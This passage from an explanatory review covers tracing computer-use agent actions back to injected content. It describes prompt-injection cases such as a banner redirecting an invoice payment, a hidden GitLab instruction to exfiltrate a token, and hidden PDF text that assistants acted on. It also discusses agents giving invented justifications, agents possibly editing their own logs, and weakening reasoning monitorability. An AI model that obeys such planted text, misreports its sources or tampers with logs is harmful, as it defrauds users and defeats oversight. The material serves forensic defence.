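| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six effects of corrupting the text were statistically significant, and none of the effects of replacing the crops were. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops. They blame the training, which rewarded models for zooming whether or not the crop showed anything useful.

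The experiment probably understates how much the crops matter. The researchers kept the written steps fixed when they replaced a crop, and those steps may already have described what the original crop showed. The model also still had the full picture. As with the two identical banners, damaging one copy of the information reveals little if another copy survives. Average accuracy can also stay about the same when some answers become right and others become wrong.

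A second check doesn't have this problem. On V* Bench, GPT-4o judged that the crops supported the model's answer in only 50% of cases for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel-Reasoner.

Liu, Pan and colleagues then trained a model with an extra reward when another model could answer the question from the crops alone. The reward was larger when the crops were small. The share of supporting crops rose to 61%, and replacing the crops now lowered the score on V* Bench by 3.66 points. Corrupting the text lowered it by 17.80 points, so the written steps still mattered far more. Even if a log shows that an agent zoomed in on the invoice, the agent may therefore not have taken the account number from there.

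### Trusting what is already written

If the written steps matter this much, a false statement in them could determine an action even when the screen contradicts it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Checking* by writing the first sentence of a model's reasoning themselves. For a photo of a person in a black cap, for example, that sentence could state that the cap was red. The model then continued reasoning with the photo still in its input.

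They ran ten open models on 3,000 questions about everyday photos, charts and pages of mathematics. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one. The averages were as follows:

| Type of image | Correct after a neutral sentence | Correct after a false sentence | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% |
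| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% |

Uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain these results. Models recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time even on photo questions they answered with a probability above 0.99 without it. Recovery on photos varied widely between models, with Gemma 4 26B recovering in 84.0% of cases and ERNIE 4.5-VL in 16.2%.

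The models corrected the sentence much more often when Lyu and colleagues replaced the photo with a written description containing the same fact, and average recovery rose from 50% to 86%. An agent that reads an accessibility tree as well as a screenshot might therefore catch more of its own misreadings, although the experiment didn't test agents.

Recovery fell further when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image". The researchers had written this phrase, and the claim it introduced contradicted the image. An auditor would particularly want to see such a phrase because it seems to identify the source of the claim.

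Moving the same false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt had opposite effects on different models. Kimi-VL's recovery rate on photos rose from 17% to 64%, but Gemma 4's fell from 84% to 37%. A model's reliance on its own reasoning is evidently a poor predictor of its reliance on what the user says.

In a sample of 3,000 outputs, more than half of the successful corrections used the true fact without mentioning the false one. Outputs that adopted the false answer almost never mentioned the conflict with the image, although the models still directed attention to the object in question. Further training on examples of successful correction raised the overall correction rate from 61.1% to 88.4% in InternVL3.5 and from 70.3% to 85.2% in MiMo-VL.

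The experiment partly supports the case for reading the model's reasoning, because it shows that the written steps can change the answer. But it also shows that those steps can be wrong about where a fact came from. An agent that misreads 4471 on an invoice as 4417 and writes down the wrong number may keep using it and attributing it to the invoice, even with the invoice open.

### Seen or thought?

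The reasoning would be more useful if models could distinguish what they saw from what they supplied themselves. The agent that credited WebMD with a statement about burnout that never appeared on its screen apparently couldn't. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by placing a concept directly in a model's internal state, whereas a planted banner reaches the model through its normal input.

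They first found a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents a concept, such as "airplane". While the model wrote its answer, they added that direction to its vector $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original. They told the model that a researcher might insert a thought, and asked what it saw in the picture, whether a thought had been inserted, and what that thought was.

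With a plain grey picture, Gemma 3 27B correctly identified the inserted concept as a thought in 34.7% of trials. It reported an insertion in only 3 of 972 trials without one. The ability is real, because the model rarely named the concept under prompts that weren't about inserted thoughts. None of the other five models showed a similar advantage. Qwen3-VL detected 61% of insertions but could seldom name the concept.

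Gemma was much worse at identifying where the concept came from. It reported seeing the concept in the grey picture in 22.7% of trials, and in 51% when the insertion was twice as strong. When the picture showed an unrelated object, correct identification fell to 2.7%. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues inserted the concept at the positions that hold the image, Gemma reported seeing it in almost half of the trials and hardly ever reported an insertion. The same intervention made Gemma mention an absent object in 87% of captions for real photographs.

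Small changes to the question also altered the reports. When the prompt asked about inserted thoughts before asking what was in the picture, correct identification fell to zero. With another wording, Gemma reported an inserted thought for 93% of untouched pictures, often an association such as "temptation" for an apple.

These interventions are artificial, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary agent confuses memory with sight. But the interventions do show that a model can sincerely report seeing something that was never in the image, in the sense that its internal state represents the thing as present. So an auditor should compare any statement like "the screen shows 9026" with the saved screenshot, which takes seconds.

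### From explanation to hypothesis

He et al. reject the agent's own explanations as a basis for AttriGuard. They argue that a hijacked agent can invent a justification afterwards that makes the malicious action look reasonable, and that attackers can exploit this. They prefer to rerun the agent because this tests it from outside.

Their objection is convincing when an agent is questioned after an incident. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, because it helped produce the action. It also predicts the action fairly well. Among 24,451 outputs that followed a false sentence, Lyu and colleagues found only 22 in which the reasoning settled on the true answer but the model then gave the false one. More often, in 742 cases, the model returned to the true answer after its reasoning had settled on the false one.

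An attacker can influence this earlier reasoning too. If the banner claims that the supplier has changed banks, the agent may repeat that as its own reason for using the new account. The payment will then look sensible in the log. This harms attribution less than it seems to, because the auditor can trace the stated reason back to the banner.

Supporters of reading the reasoning can accept most of He and colleagues' objection and still use the reasoning to decide what to test. If it mentions a notice about changed payment details, the auditor can alter the digits in that notice and rerun the step. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent's explanation was true. The rerun has to start from a point before the agent wrote the number down, because reasoning left in place can keep the attack going, as in CausalArmor's example of the landlord's letter.

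This can save a lot of work, because a single sentence of reasoning may spare the auditor from testing every possible group of inputs.

However, the reasoning can suggest a test that is too narrow. In 35 of the 49 polygon scenes where both cues were present and Qwen2.5-VL chose the endorsed wrong answer, its explanation mentioned only the written hint. An auditor who relied on that explanation would remove the hint and leave the marks, which on their own misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes. The answer would usually stay the same, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the hint had no effect. Removing all the third-party content first is safer, as with the duplicate banners.

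When the reasoning mentions nothing suspicious, the auditor still has to test all the third-party content. This may become more common. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives evidence that written reasoning in particular will become harder to monitor, partly because stronger base models can solve more problems without writing out steps.

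## The case for recording where content came from, and what an audit needs

Even when an agent writes down none of its reasoning, software can record the pages it opens, the tool results it receives and the calls it makes as they happen. A forensic approach to attribution starts from these records. The auditor uses them to reconstruct the path from the source of some content to the action, and treats the model's reasoning or internal states as supporting evidence.

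In the invoice case, a rerun can show that the banner changed the payment, but not who put the banner there. If the browser recorded that the invoice came from the supplier's email and the banner from an unrelated advertising server, the auditor can identify the banner's source without testing the model. Records can also rule out explanations. For example, if the user's list of saved payees never entered the agent's input, the agent didn't get the attacker's account number from there.

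Records are weaker evidence that the agent used what it received. *Causal Agent Replay* points out that logs show what happened but not which step caused the failure. On the Who&When benchmark, the best language-model judges pick the right step only about 14% of the time. A tracing tool therefore needs a way to connect content to actions.

### From a suspicious action back to its source

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a web page and upload it to a GitHub repository. The page contains a planted instruction. Between the steps of the real task, the agent registers an attacker's login key, reads the user's email, verifies the GitHub account and clears its working memory.

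Suppose somebody notices only the cleared memory. That call took no input from the earlier ones, so following data from call to call wouldn't lead back to the login key, which is the more urgent problem because it may still work. AgentTracer looks for the decisions that connect the calls instead:

1. **Find the event.** The auditor supplies the suspicious action. The software searches the log for matching calls, newest first, and cuts out the stretch between the user's preceding request and the action.
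2. **Connect the calls.** The software ignores failed calls. It turns each page, email or file that a tool returned into a node in a graph, and labels the nodes that came from outside. A language model then reads the agent's written reasoning and extracts what each decision relied on, what the agent meant to do and what it expected to get. If a decision matches a real tool call, it becomes a link in the graph.
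3. **Work out what the user authorised.** The software divides the request into steps and assigns each to one of 11 kinds of operation, such as reading or sending. A prepared knowledge base adds the supporting actions each kind normally needs. Permission to send a report includes finding and reading it, for instance, but not sending it to an extra recipient.
4. **Mark the deviations.** The software compares each link's action, target and conditions (such as the amount of a payment) with the authorised steps. A link that fits none of them counts as a deviation.
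5. **Trace back.** Starting from the suspicious action, the software follows only deviating links. If the trail begins at outside content, AgentTracer names that content as the injection source, the log line where it arrived as the point of entry, and the calls in between as the attack chain. If the trail begins anywhere else, AgentTracer doesn't report an injection, because the agent may simply have made a mistake.

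The third step handles delegation, which caused MELON's false alarms. If the user writes "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add tasks, and its authority doesn't extend to other files it mentions. This is close to what the invoice case needs. But a screenshot-based agent receives the invoice and the banner in one image, so AgentTracer would presumably treat them as one authorised source. It would also have no deviation to trace if an attacker changed the account number in the invoice itself.

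### How well AgentTracer does

Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and tested 300 logs of successful attacks from each. To make the search realistic, they mixed the attacks into a pool of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls, collected over five months in an environment for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

| Result | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
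| Attacks recognised as injections | 98.67% | 96.00% |
| Point of entry correct | 93.33% | 95.00% |
| Attack steps recovered | 89.24% | 91.25% |
| Recovered steps that belonged to the attack | 91.11% | 96.00% |

In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the exact point of entry in 94%. The best of five other tracing tools, AgentArmor, found it in 76%, and Codex found it in 70% when it read the logs directly. AgentArmor recovered more of the attack steps (94% against 88%), but almost half of the steps it returned were unrelated to the attack. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival tools from published descriptions, so the exact margins are uncertain.

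AgentTracer's errors had two main causes. The language model sometimes misread the agent's reasoning or failed to recognise that two names referred to the same file or account. Agents also strayed from the request even when there was no attack, which added misleading branches to the graph.

AgentTracer relies on the agent's written reasoning. When Yao and colleagues connected calls by their order in time instead, the share of entry points identified correctly fell from 91% to 74% on another set of 100 attacks. This reliance is a weakness because models often leave out what changed their answer. As a safeguard, AgentTracer keeps only decisions that match real tool calls, but a match proves that the agent made the call, not that it did so for the reason it wrote down.

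A larger gap in the evaluation is that every log in the full tracing tests contained a successful attack. Yao and colleagues also examined 100 runs without attacks, in which AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) as deviations. But they didn't trace any suspicious action in those runs back to a source, so we don't know how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute an agent's own mistake to a web page.

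### Judging a whole run

AgentTracer starts from an action that someone already suspects. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, describes a system that detects whether a run contains an attack.

In one example, the user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The page contains a hidden instruction to create an access token and send it to the attacker. The agent opens the settings, finds the token page, creates a token, prepares a web request and sends it. Any one of these steps could belong to a legitimate task, so a detector that checks them one at a time may miss the attack.

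Their system, CausalTrace, turns the run into a causal graph. Its links show where one step uses data from another, where trust passes between sources, and where one step makes a later one possible. It then applies Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting an intervention's effects from a causal graph, to estimate whether the harm would have occurred if the injection had been blocked. Mothukuri and Parizi tested it on crowdsourced runs, agent benchmarks and more realistic scenarios, and found that it detected attacks better than tools that inspect only content.

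CausalTrace answers the same question as a rerun, but it calculates the answer from the graph and needs little work from a language model. The answer therefore depends on the graph being right. If the software misses the link from a screenshot to a payment, the result will be that the banner did not cause the payment, even if it did. CausalTrace also looks for untrusted content that drives a sensitive action the user never requested, so it is likely to misjudge delegated payments too.

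### What one real agent leaves on disk

Both tools depend on a good log. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what agents store by studying OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared consecutive copies to see what had changed.

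The session transcripts were the most informative source. They contain the conversation, the reasoning the model's provider returned, and each tool call with its arguments and result. For Telegram messages, they also include the sender's name, account number and the time, which is the kind of source information an auditor wants. Backups of the configuration file help show which settings applied at a given time.

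Other evidence is deleted or never recorded. OpenClaw doesn't store the complete input it assembled for the model, and its startup routine deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Those logs can include the only list of the tools available to the model. For some current models, including Claude and Gemini, the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, so the transcript can't include the full text.

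Some labels in the transcripts are misleading. When OpenClaw gives part of a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript can label the instruction as a user message even though the main agent wrote it. If a web page had hijacked the main agent, an auditor who trusted that label would blame the user for the attacker's instruction. Gruber and Hilgert advise following the saved session identifiers back to the main agent.

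They also propose a scale for how much of an action the agent decided for itself. The user may have instructed the action directly, or the agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction or started it on its own initiative. If the evidence doesn't support any of these, the action is indeterminate. An auditor can use this last category for a payment when nobody saved the screenshot the agent acted on.

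However, the scale measures only how far an action departs from the user's instruction, not whether a third party influenced it. In the invoice case, the user ordered a payment, but not to the attacker's account. Calling the choice of account the agent's interpretation would leave out the attacker, so an auditor would have to record separately whose content led the agent to act as it did.

Gruber and Hilgert also found that identical requests left different traces. OpenClaw sometimes handled a request for a reminder by creating a scheduled job and sometimes by editing a file of periodic tasks. A rerun that handles the request differently therefore doesn't show that the original record is wrong.

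### Who can reach which evidence

How much an auditor can establish also depends on their access to the system's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process for investigators with full, partial or no access. In all three cases, the investigator collects, preserves and analyses evidence, then reports the result.

Their running example is an invented financial-advice agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

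| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider (full access) | Weights, training data, configuration | Poisoned training examples led to the steering | High |
| Firm that uses the agent (partial access) | Prompts, logs, tool calls, stored documents | A suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour | Medium |
| Regulator (inputs and outputs only) | Transcripts and reported version numbers | The harm is systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

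The ranking follows from the example, in which the model's training was at fault, and would probably be different for injected content. The provider could establish whether the model had read the real account number, but the firm's records would be better evidence of where the banner came from.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the processor running the model goes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The input assembled for the model is next, and is usually lost with the request unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last longest. They suggest starting with the reachable evidence that is most likely to vanish, even if more durable evidence would explain more. For an agent that handles payments, this means deciding what to log before anything goes wrong.

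A firm that rents its model can't rely on logging alone, because the provider may update or retire the model before an investigation starts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an action to the exact model, configuration and retrieved material behind it. No standard mechanism for this exists yet. They describe their process as a first scaffold, and nobody has tested it on a collection of real investigations.

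### Why a screenshot isn't enough

Saving every screenshot can fail to preserve what an agent saw. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows this with a small experiment. Howard prepared two versions of an algebra quiz as PDF files. Both displayed the same five problems and an optional challenge. But a PDF can contain machine-readable text that differs from what it displays, and in one version this text included a sixth problem, $t^2 - 11t + 24 = 0$.

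Howard gave each file to Claude and Codex in a new session and asked for a complete answer sheet. With the ordinary file, both answered the problems on the page. With the altered file, both also solved the sixth problem, correctly finding 3 and 8. Claude noted that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that "embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions".

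The hidden text also contained more obvious instructions, including one to identify the model and one involving a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly followed these, so both had some ability to separate the document from commands inside it, yet both still expanded the task because of invisible text. Each assistant was run only once per file, which is enough to show that this can happen but not to estimate how often.

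An auditor who has only an image of the page would see five problems and a challenge. The model also answered a sixth problem, which isn't visible in the image, so the auditor might well conclude that the model had made it up. A hidden account number in a PDF invoice could mislead an auditor in the same way, with more serious results. Recording the file as the source wouldn't be enough, because the visible and hidden problems came in the same file. The log has to store the text that the software extracted as a separate record from the image.

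### What the log must hold

A rerun can depend on the model version, preprocessing, sampling settings, random seed, retrieved documents and the state of the tools, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun. For a computer-use agent, that leads to roughly this list:

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact image sent to the model, after resizing and cropping | Small print may be legible on the user's screen but not in the reduced image, and click positions may refer to the reduced image |
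| Extracted text, including PDF text layers and accessibility trees | It can contain content that nobody could see on the page |
| The complete assembled input, with system prompt, tool descriptions, history and memory | The attacker's number may survive only in the agent's earlier notes |
| Exact model version, and any switch between models | A newer version may respond differently |
| Sampling settings, and the random seed if there is one | They affect how often the same input leads to the same action |
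| Reasoning, tool calls, arguments and results, with times and identifiers | They show when the agent chose the account and which later calls only carried out that choice |
| Permissions, and any approval by a person | They show what the agent was allowed to do and whether somebody confirmed the payment |
| The origin of each piece of content | It separates the supplier from the attacker |

The origin of content is the hardest item to record for an agent that reads screenshots. A browser tracks which server supplied each element of a page and where the element was drawn, but a screenshot preserves neither the server's name nor the element's boundaries. Developers could save a map of the elements and their origins with each screenshot. An auditor could then match a banner's pixels to a server, but the map would not show whether an invoice had been edited.

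The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. AgentTracer assumes that attackers can't alter the log, but OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, where an agent with permission to run commands may be able to edit them. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the runtime logs, since a tool call that appears only in the runtime logs may be a sign of tampering. This comparison has to happen before the runtime logs expire.

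Storing complete logs creates a security risk. Screenshots of a bank's website contain account numbers, balances and other people's names, so a company that keeps them all gives thieves a new target. Keeping full records only for consequential actions such as payments would reduce the risk, but those records could miss the step where the agent read the attacker's account number. A reasonable compromise is to keep everything for a short time and preserve the whole session if the agent takes a consequential action.

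### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the amended text, which requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.

Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organisations that use the systems have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU internal-governance rules must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires.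 An organisation that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Under the new timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

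Many computer-use agents will fall outside these rules. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, so an agent that only pays a company's invoices probably isn't high-risk. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify in detail what to record. Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the times of use and the input data that led to a match, only for certain biometric identification systems. A company might well meet the general requirement by logging tool calls and their times, without keeping the resized screenshots needed for a rerun.

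Older forensic standards have a similar gap. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that several of them, including SP 800-86 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provide useful foundations but don't describe prompts, retrieved content or tool-call records in detail.

### Screening every action or investigating one

Once a company has good logs, it could run an attribution test on every action in them. The trouble is that almost all actions are innocent. Suppose injected content drives 1 action in 10,000, and a test detects 99% of those but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million actions, 100 are injection-driven and the test catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

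$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. To make half of the alarms right, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

With the same test, the result depends heavily on which actions the company examines:

| Share of examined actions that injected content drove | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 200 | 33% |
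| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Checking only payments to new accounts, for example, might move a company from the first row towards the second. A second test on the flagged actions would help too. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were independent, about 98 real cases and 100 false ones would remain. But the mistakes are likely to overlap, because a request such as "Pay this invoice" can confuse several methods for the same reason.

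Screening can still be useful with a 1% hit rate. If an alarm only makes the agent ask the user for confirmation, interrupting about one action in a hundred may be acceptable in order to stop nearly every attack. But treating the same alarm as proof that a supplier's web page had attacked the agent would be unacceptable.

AgentTracer starts from a known suspicious action and traces back from it, which avoids nearly all false deviations. If it wrongly marked 3.5% of the 9,000 ordinary tool calls in its log pool, it would produce about 320 false deviations, while a typical attack in its tests involved about three calls.

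An auditor investigating a known incident has much stronger evidence of an injection than somebody who screens every action. The money has already gone to an account the supplier doesn't recognise, so an injection is far more likely than 1 in 10,000. It still isn't certain, because the agent may have misread the invoice or the supplier may have printed the wrong number.

The 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for incidents, though. Developers usually measure false alarms on actions where nothing has gone wrong. A harmful mistake by the agent departs from the user's request much as an attack does, so a tracing tool is more likely to confuse the two. To measure that risk for AgentTracer, researchers would have to trace both successful attacks and harmful actions that no attack caused, and count how often the tool attributed the latter to outside content.

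## Does text or image win when they conflict?

Modality dominance is a tendency to follow one modality when image and text conflict. If agents nearly always followed text, an auditor investigating a known incident could start with the user's messages, the accessibility tree and the agent's own notes, and a missing screenshot would matter much less. If they nearly always followed images, the auditor could start with the screenshot. Several papers report that text dominates, but if the tendency varies with the model and the situation, a general presumption is of little use and each action needs its own test.

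### Attention per token

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared how much attention models pay to text tokens and to other tokens while writing an answer. Their Modality Dominance Index is

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

where $A_T$ is the total attention on the text tokens, $|T|$ is the number of those tokens, and $A_O$ and $|O|$ are the same quantities for the image. An index above 1 means that the average text token gets more attention than the average image token. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answering exam questions that need a picture, the index rises from 2.26 in the first two layers to 33.10 in the last two.

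A high index does not mean that text gets more attention overall, because an image usually has far more tokens than the question about it. If a model splits its attention equally between 1,000 image tokens and 25 text tokens, the index is 40. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL, the image tokens received 54.4% of the attention.

The index can also change a lot when the content doesn't. When Wu and colleagues repeated the same audio tokens ten times, an audio model's index rose from 1.16 to 8.70. They also removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5, using a method that tries to keep the informative ones. The index fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy barely changed (from 33.2% to 33.7%).

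Another test by Wu and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that a high index means text decides the answer. They sorted questions by LLaVA-1.5's index, then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest index and rose from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest, so the image mattered most where text supposedly dominated most. They conclude that the model underuses images on the questions that most depend on them. A simpler reading is that attention per token is a poor guide to influence, which would fit the earlier finding that some heavily attended patches contribute almost nothing. Wu and colleagues also say that the index isn't a causal measure.

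### False descriptions

Experiments that create a conflict and record the answer provide better evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models a question, an image and a short text that supported a wrong answer. They also recorded what each model answered from the image alone and from the text alone. Using only the questions on which those two answers differed, they calculated a text preference ratio:

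$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of cases in which the model, given both inputs, repeated its text-only answer, and $p_{\text{img}}$ is the share in which it repeated its image-only answer. The ratios for seven of the models were:

| Model | Photos | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |
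| Molmo 7B | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |

Deng and colleagues describe the overall pattern as "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT, whose accuracy on photos fell from 79% to 29% when it was also given a false description, but it doesn't fit Claude Sonnet. Qwen2-VL would count as text-dominant on mathematics and image-dominant on web pages. The researchers also warned every model that the text might contain errors, so the models could have favored the text more often without the warning.

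The web-page test is the closest to what an agent does. The models received a web page's HTML code and screenshot, and had to name the brand. When the code contained a false brand name, the commercial models nearly always relied on the screenshot, but Molmo's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%.

These preferences are also easy to reduce with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy when photos came with false descriptions rose from 29% to 71%. A ratio measured on one version of a model may therefore be badly wrong for the next. Telling a model which input to use had much less effect. Qwen2-VL's average text preference was 16.8% when instructed to focus on the text and 14.2% when instructed to focus on the image.

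### Chest X-rays

The strongest recent evidence that text wins comes from medicine. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 240 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The models then received the X-ray with misleading material that pointed to the wrong finding. The table shows averages across the models and includes only cases that a model had answered correctly from the X-ray alone.

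| Misleading material | Correct answer abandoned | Of those, switched to the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan, as text | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report, as text | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note, as text | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Another patient's X-ray | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Of the answers abandoned because of text, 74.6% were replaced by the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% of those abandoned because of images. The arrow changed more answers than the false report did, but rarely to the finding it was supposed to suggest. An image can therefore change an answer without "winning", and a study that only counts which input's answer prevails will miss that effect.

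The gap probably overstates the preference for text itself. A note gives the wrong finding in words, whereas another patient's X-ray can influence only a model that can read it. These models chose the correct label for a single X-ray from a list of 12 only 8% to 36% of the time. Lee, Kim and Choi acknowledge that the visual cues may have been less specific. Some of the "correct" starting answers must also have been lucky guesses. GPT-5.5 switched to misleading text less often when a prompt warned it about conflicts.

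*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) also reports that text dominates decisions about chest X-rays, in both general and medical models, and that small changes to the prompt can reverse a correct answer based on the image. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), text-only models can be about as accurate as models that receive the scan. Text may therefore win some of these conflicts because the model was already making little use of the image.

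### The same passage as text and as a picture

A fairer contest would give both modalities equally good evidence. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, came close to this by turning written passages into images. They asked 13 models factual questions and kept only those that a model answered the same way five times in a row, so that they knew its existing answer. They then showed the model a passage that contradicted this answer, either as text or as a picture of the text. The model counted as following the passage only if it did so in all three of its attempts. The image-over-text gap is

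$$G = \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T} \times 100$$

where $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the rates at which the model followed the image version and the text version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +43 on a dataset called ConflictQA, which means it followed the image version 2.5 times as often. GPT-5.4 scored +15. Most of the open models were within 5 points of zero, and the two LLaVA models leaned towards text.

Lee, Yoon and Kim then gave each model a text passage and an image passage that contradicted both each other and the model's own answer. The table shows the gap for both orders, on ConflictQA and on a second dataset, NQ-SWAP. Positive numbers favour the image.

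| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-SWAP, image first | NQ-SWAP, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | +4 | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | +4 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −69 | +74 | +33 | +30 |
| InternVL3 8B | −93 | +59 | −47 | +22 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | −95 | −95 | −79 | −76 |

Swapping the order of the image and text reversed the preference in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of 13 on NQ-SWAP, usually in favour of whichever passage came last. On ConflictQA, for example, InternVL3 followed the text about 28 times as often as the image when the image came first, but followed the image almost four times as often as the text when the text came first. Deng and colleagues found the opposite effect in Phi-3.5, which favoured text more when the text came first.

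Image preprocessing can also affect which modality prevails. With its normal preprocessing, Qwen2.5-VL had a gap of +10 for single passages on NQ-SWAP. When Lee, Yoon and Kim resized and divided the images as LLaVA does, the gap became −37, close to LLaVA's own −35. They don't establish why, though the small print may have become harder to read. Resizing LLaVA's images as Qwen does changed little. A developer who shrinks an agent's screenshots to save money could therefore affect which modality prevails without changing the model.

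Prompting a model to consider both sources jointly can also make it favor one more strongly. With the image first, GPT-5.4 had almost no preference on ConflictQA (a gap of +2), but this prompt raised the gap to +71.

### Blurring the image

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, changed the quality of the evidence directly. They gave Qwen3-VL 8B pictures with contradictory text, then blurred the pictures in three steps:

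| Picture | Correct from the picture alone | Follows the picture in a conflict | Follows the text in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Strong blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

The model still answered correctly from the strongly blurred picture about two thirds of the time. From the text alone, it gave the answer the text supported 88% of the time. If it had divided its answers in proportion to these two figures, it would have followed the picture in more than 40% of conflicts, but it almost always followed the text, the clearer source. A modest difference in quality can therefore make one source appear almost completely dominant.

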